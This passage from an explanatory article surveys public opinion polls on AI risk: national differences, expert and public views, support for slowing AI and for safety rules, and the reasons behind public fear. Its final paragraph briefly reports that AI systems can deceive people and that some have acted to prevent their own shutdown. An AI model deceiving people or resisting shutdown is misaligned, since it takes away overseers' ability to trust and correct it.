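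Fear is strongest in English-speaking countries. YouGov found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative about AI than people in five western European countries. Social Europe reports that in a nine-country survey, 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. The contrast with the rest of the world is greater. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that half of Americans but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

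Gallup's result is compatible with Politico's, because people can feel positive about a technology and still think it might one day go terribly wrong. But most polls about extinction come from a few rich Western countries, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of such research, warns against assuming that people elsewhere would answer the same way.

### The public and the researchers

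The public and the experts disagree most about whether AI will do good. In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

Researchers and the public are closer on catastrophe than on benefits, as far as their views can be compared. About half of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or more, and 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. These results are fairly close if people consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction moderate. Both groups also seldom raise the subject unprompted. Few voters list AI among their main issues, and few researchers name extinction when asked for their main concern.

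In Pew's surveys, most of the public (59 per cent) and most of the experts (55 per cent) also had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of the public had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot.

### What people want done

Most people want AI companies to slow down, and far fewer want them to stop. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 per cent of Americans wanted development to slow, and another 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not end it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good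 and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

Support for safety rules is broader still. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent told Public First they would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety. The main exception is Trump's voters, nearly half of whom thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

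One reason to be careful with such large majorities is that respondents don't have to give anything up. Slowing the AI industry might delay new medicines or weaken the stock market, but few pollsters mention such drawbacks. When Politico's question did mention "significant benefits" on the other side, just under half of respondents in the United States supported a pause, still well above the 31 per cent who wanted development to continue.

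Some of the polls come from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wrote the 2023 letter asking for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Just under two thirds thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should build it at all. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, in a survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours caution. Such groups have a reason to choose questions that favour their cause, but pollsters with no stake get similar answers, so a majority probably does want AI to go slower.

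People are much less sure who should be in charge. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, the largest group of voters, 28 per cent, wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, ahead of state governments and Congress. That is a strange choice for a country that distrusts the industry so heavily, and it suggests that many people have thought more about the danger of AI than about what to do about it.

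### Does talk of extinction crowd out everything else?

Several critics of September's coverage complained that talk of the apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, had already tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or praised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various dangers.

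Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and false information. People cared considerably more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. So, at least within an individual, one kind of worry does not seem to reduce the other.

The critics might reply that they meant extinction could crowd other subjects out of newspapers and legislatures, which have limited room, even if readers still cared about those subjects. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also read only a few headlines, not several weeks of alarming news. But the autumn polls fit their result, because people still cared about jobs and electricity bills after weeks of headlines about the end of the world. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten Americans called it highly important for the government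 to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Two thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed new data centres.

### Are these the researchers' reasons?

The argument that persuades researchers depends on machines that improve their own successors. Pollsters rarely ask about that, so there is no direct evidence of how many people have heard of it. The indirect evidence suggests that it plays a small part in what the public believes.

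Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), was most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he discussed the larger danger, he referred to *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that." The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise found that voters were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about AI escaping human control.

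Distrust of AI companies is even more common. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked people what these companies were trying to do. Majorities said the companies wanted to make tasks easier and to advance science and medicine, but more people, 78 per cent in each case, said the companies wanted to replace human workers and to give themselves more power. People who believe this will want strict rules whether or not AI ever designs better AI.

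Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people who distrust a company would normally dismiss its warnings as publicity. When Public First asked about this, people in all six countries tended to think that AI staff who warned of human extinction believed what they said and were not trying to promote their products. Someone can consistently believe that the leaders are reckless and that the employees are frightened, and each belief makes the other more plausible.

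That points to a better reason for the public's fear, which is that people who know the technology have said they are afraid of it. Most people who accept that smoking causes cancer have never read a study of it, and they aren't being irrational. But a belief taken on trust can be no more reliable than the testimony behind it, so people who take their view from researchers ought to be about as uncertain as the researchers are. The 17 per cent of Americans who think destruction almost certain are far more confident of it than the median researcher, who puts the chance at 10 per cent. Some of them may have ticked the most dramatic answer carelessly, as a few people do in any online poll.

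If the researchers' argument were behind the public's fear, knowing more about AI should clearly affect how worried people are, but there are only hints that it does. The Future of Life Institute gave its participants a short test of what AI can do, and those who scored well were more likely to count the risks as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. In YouGov's survey, however, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Fewer than half of the institute's participants knew that AI systems can deceive people, or that some have acted to prevent their own shutdown, two of the facts that worry researchers most.
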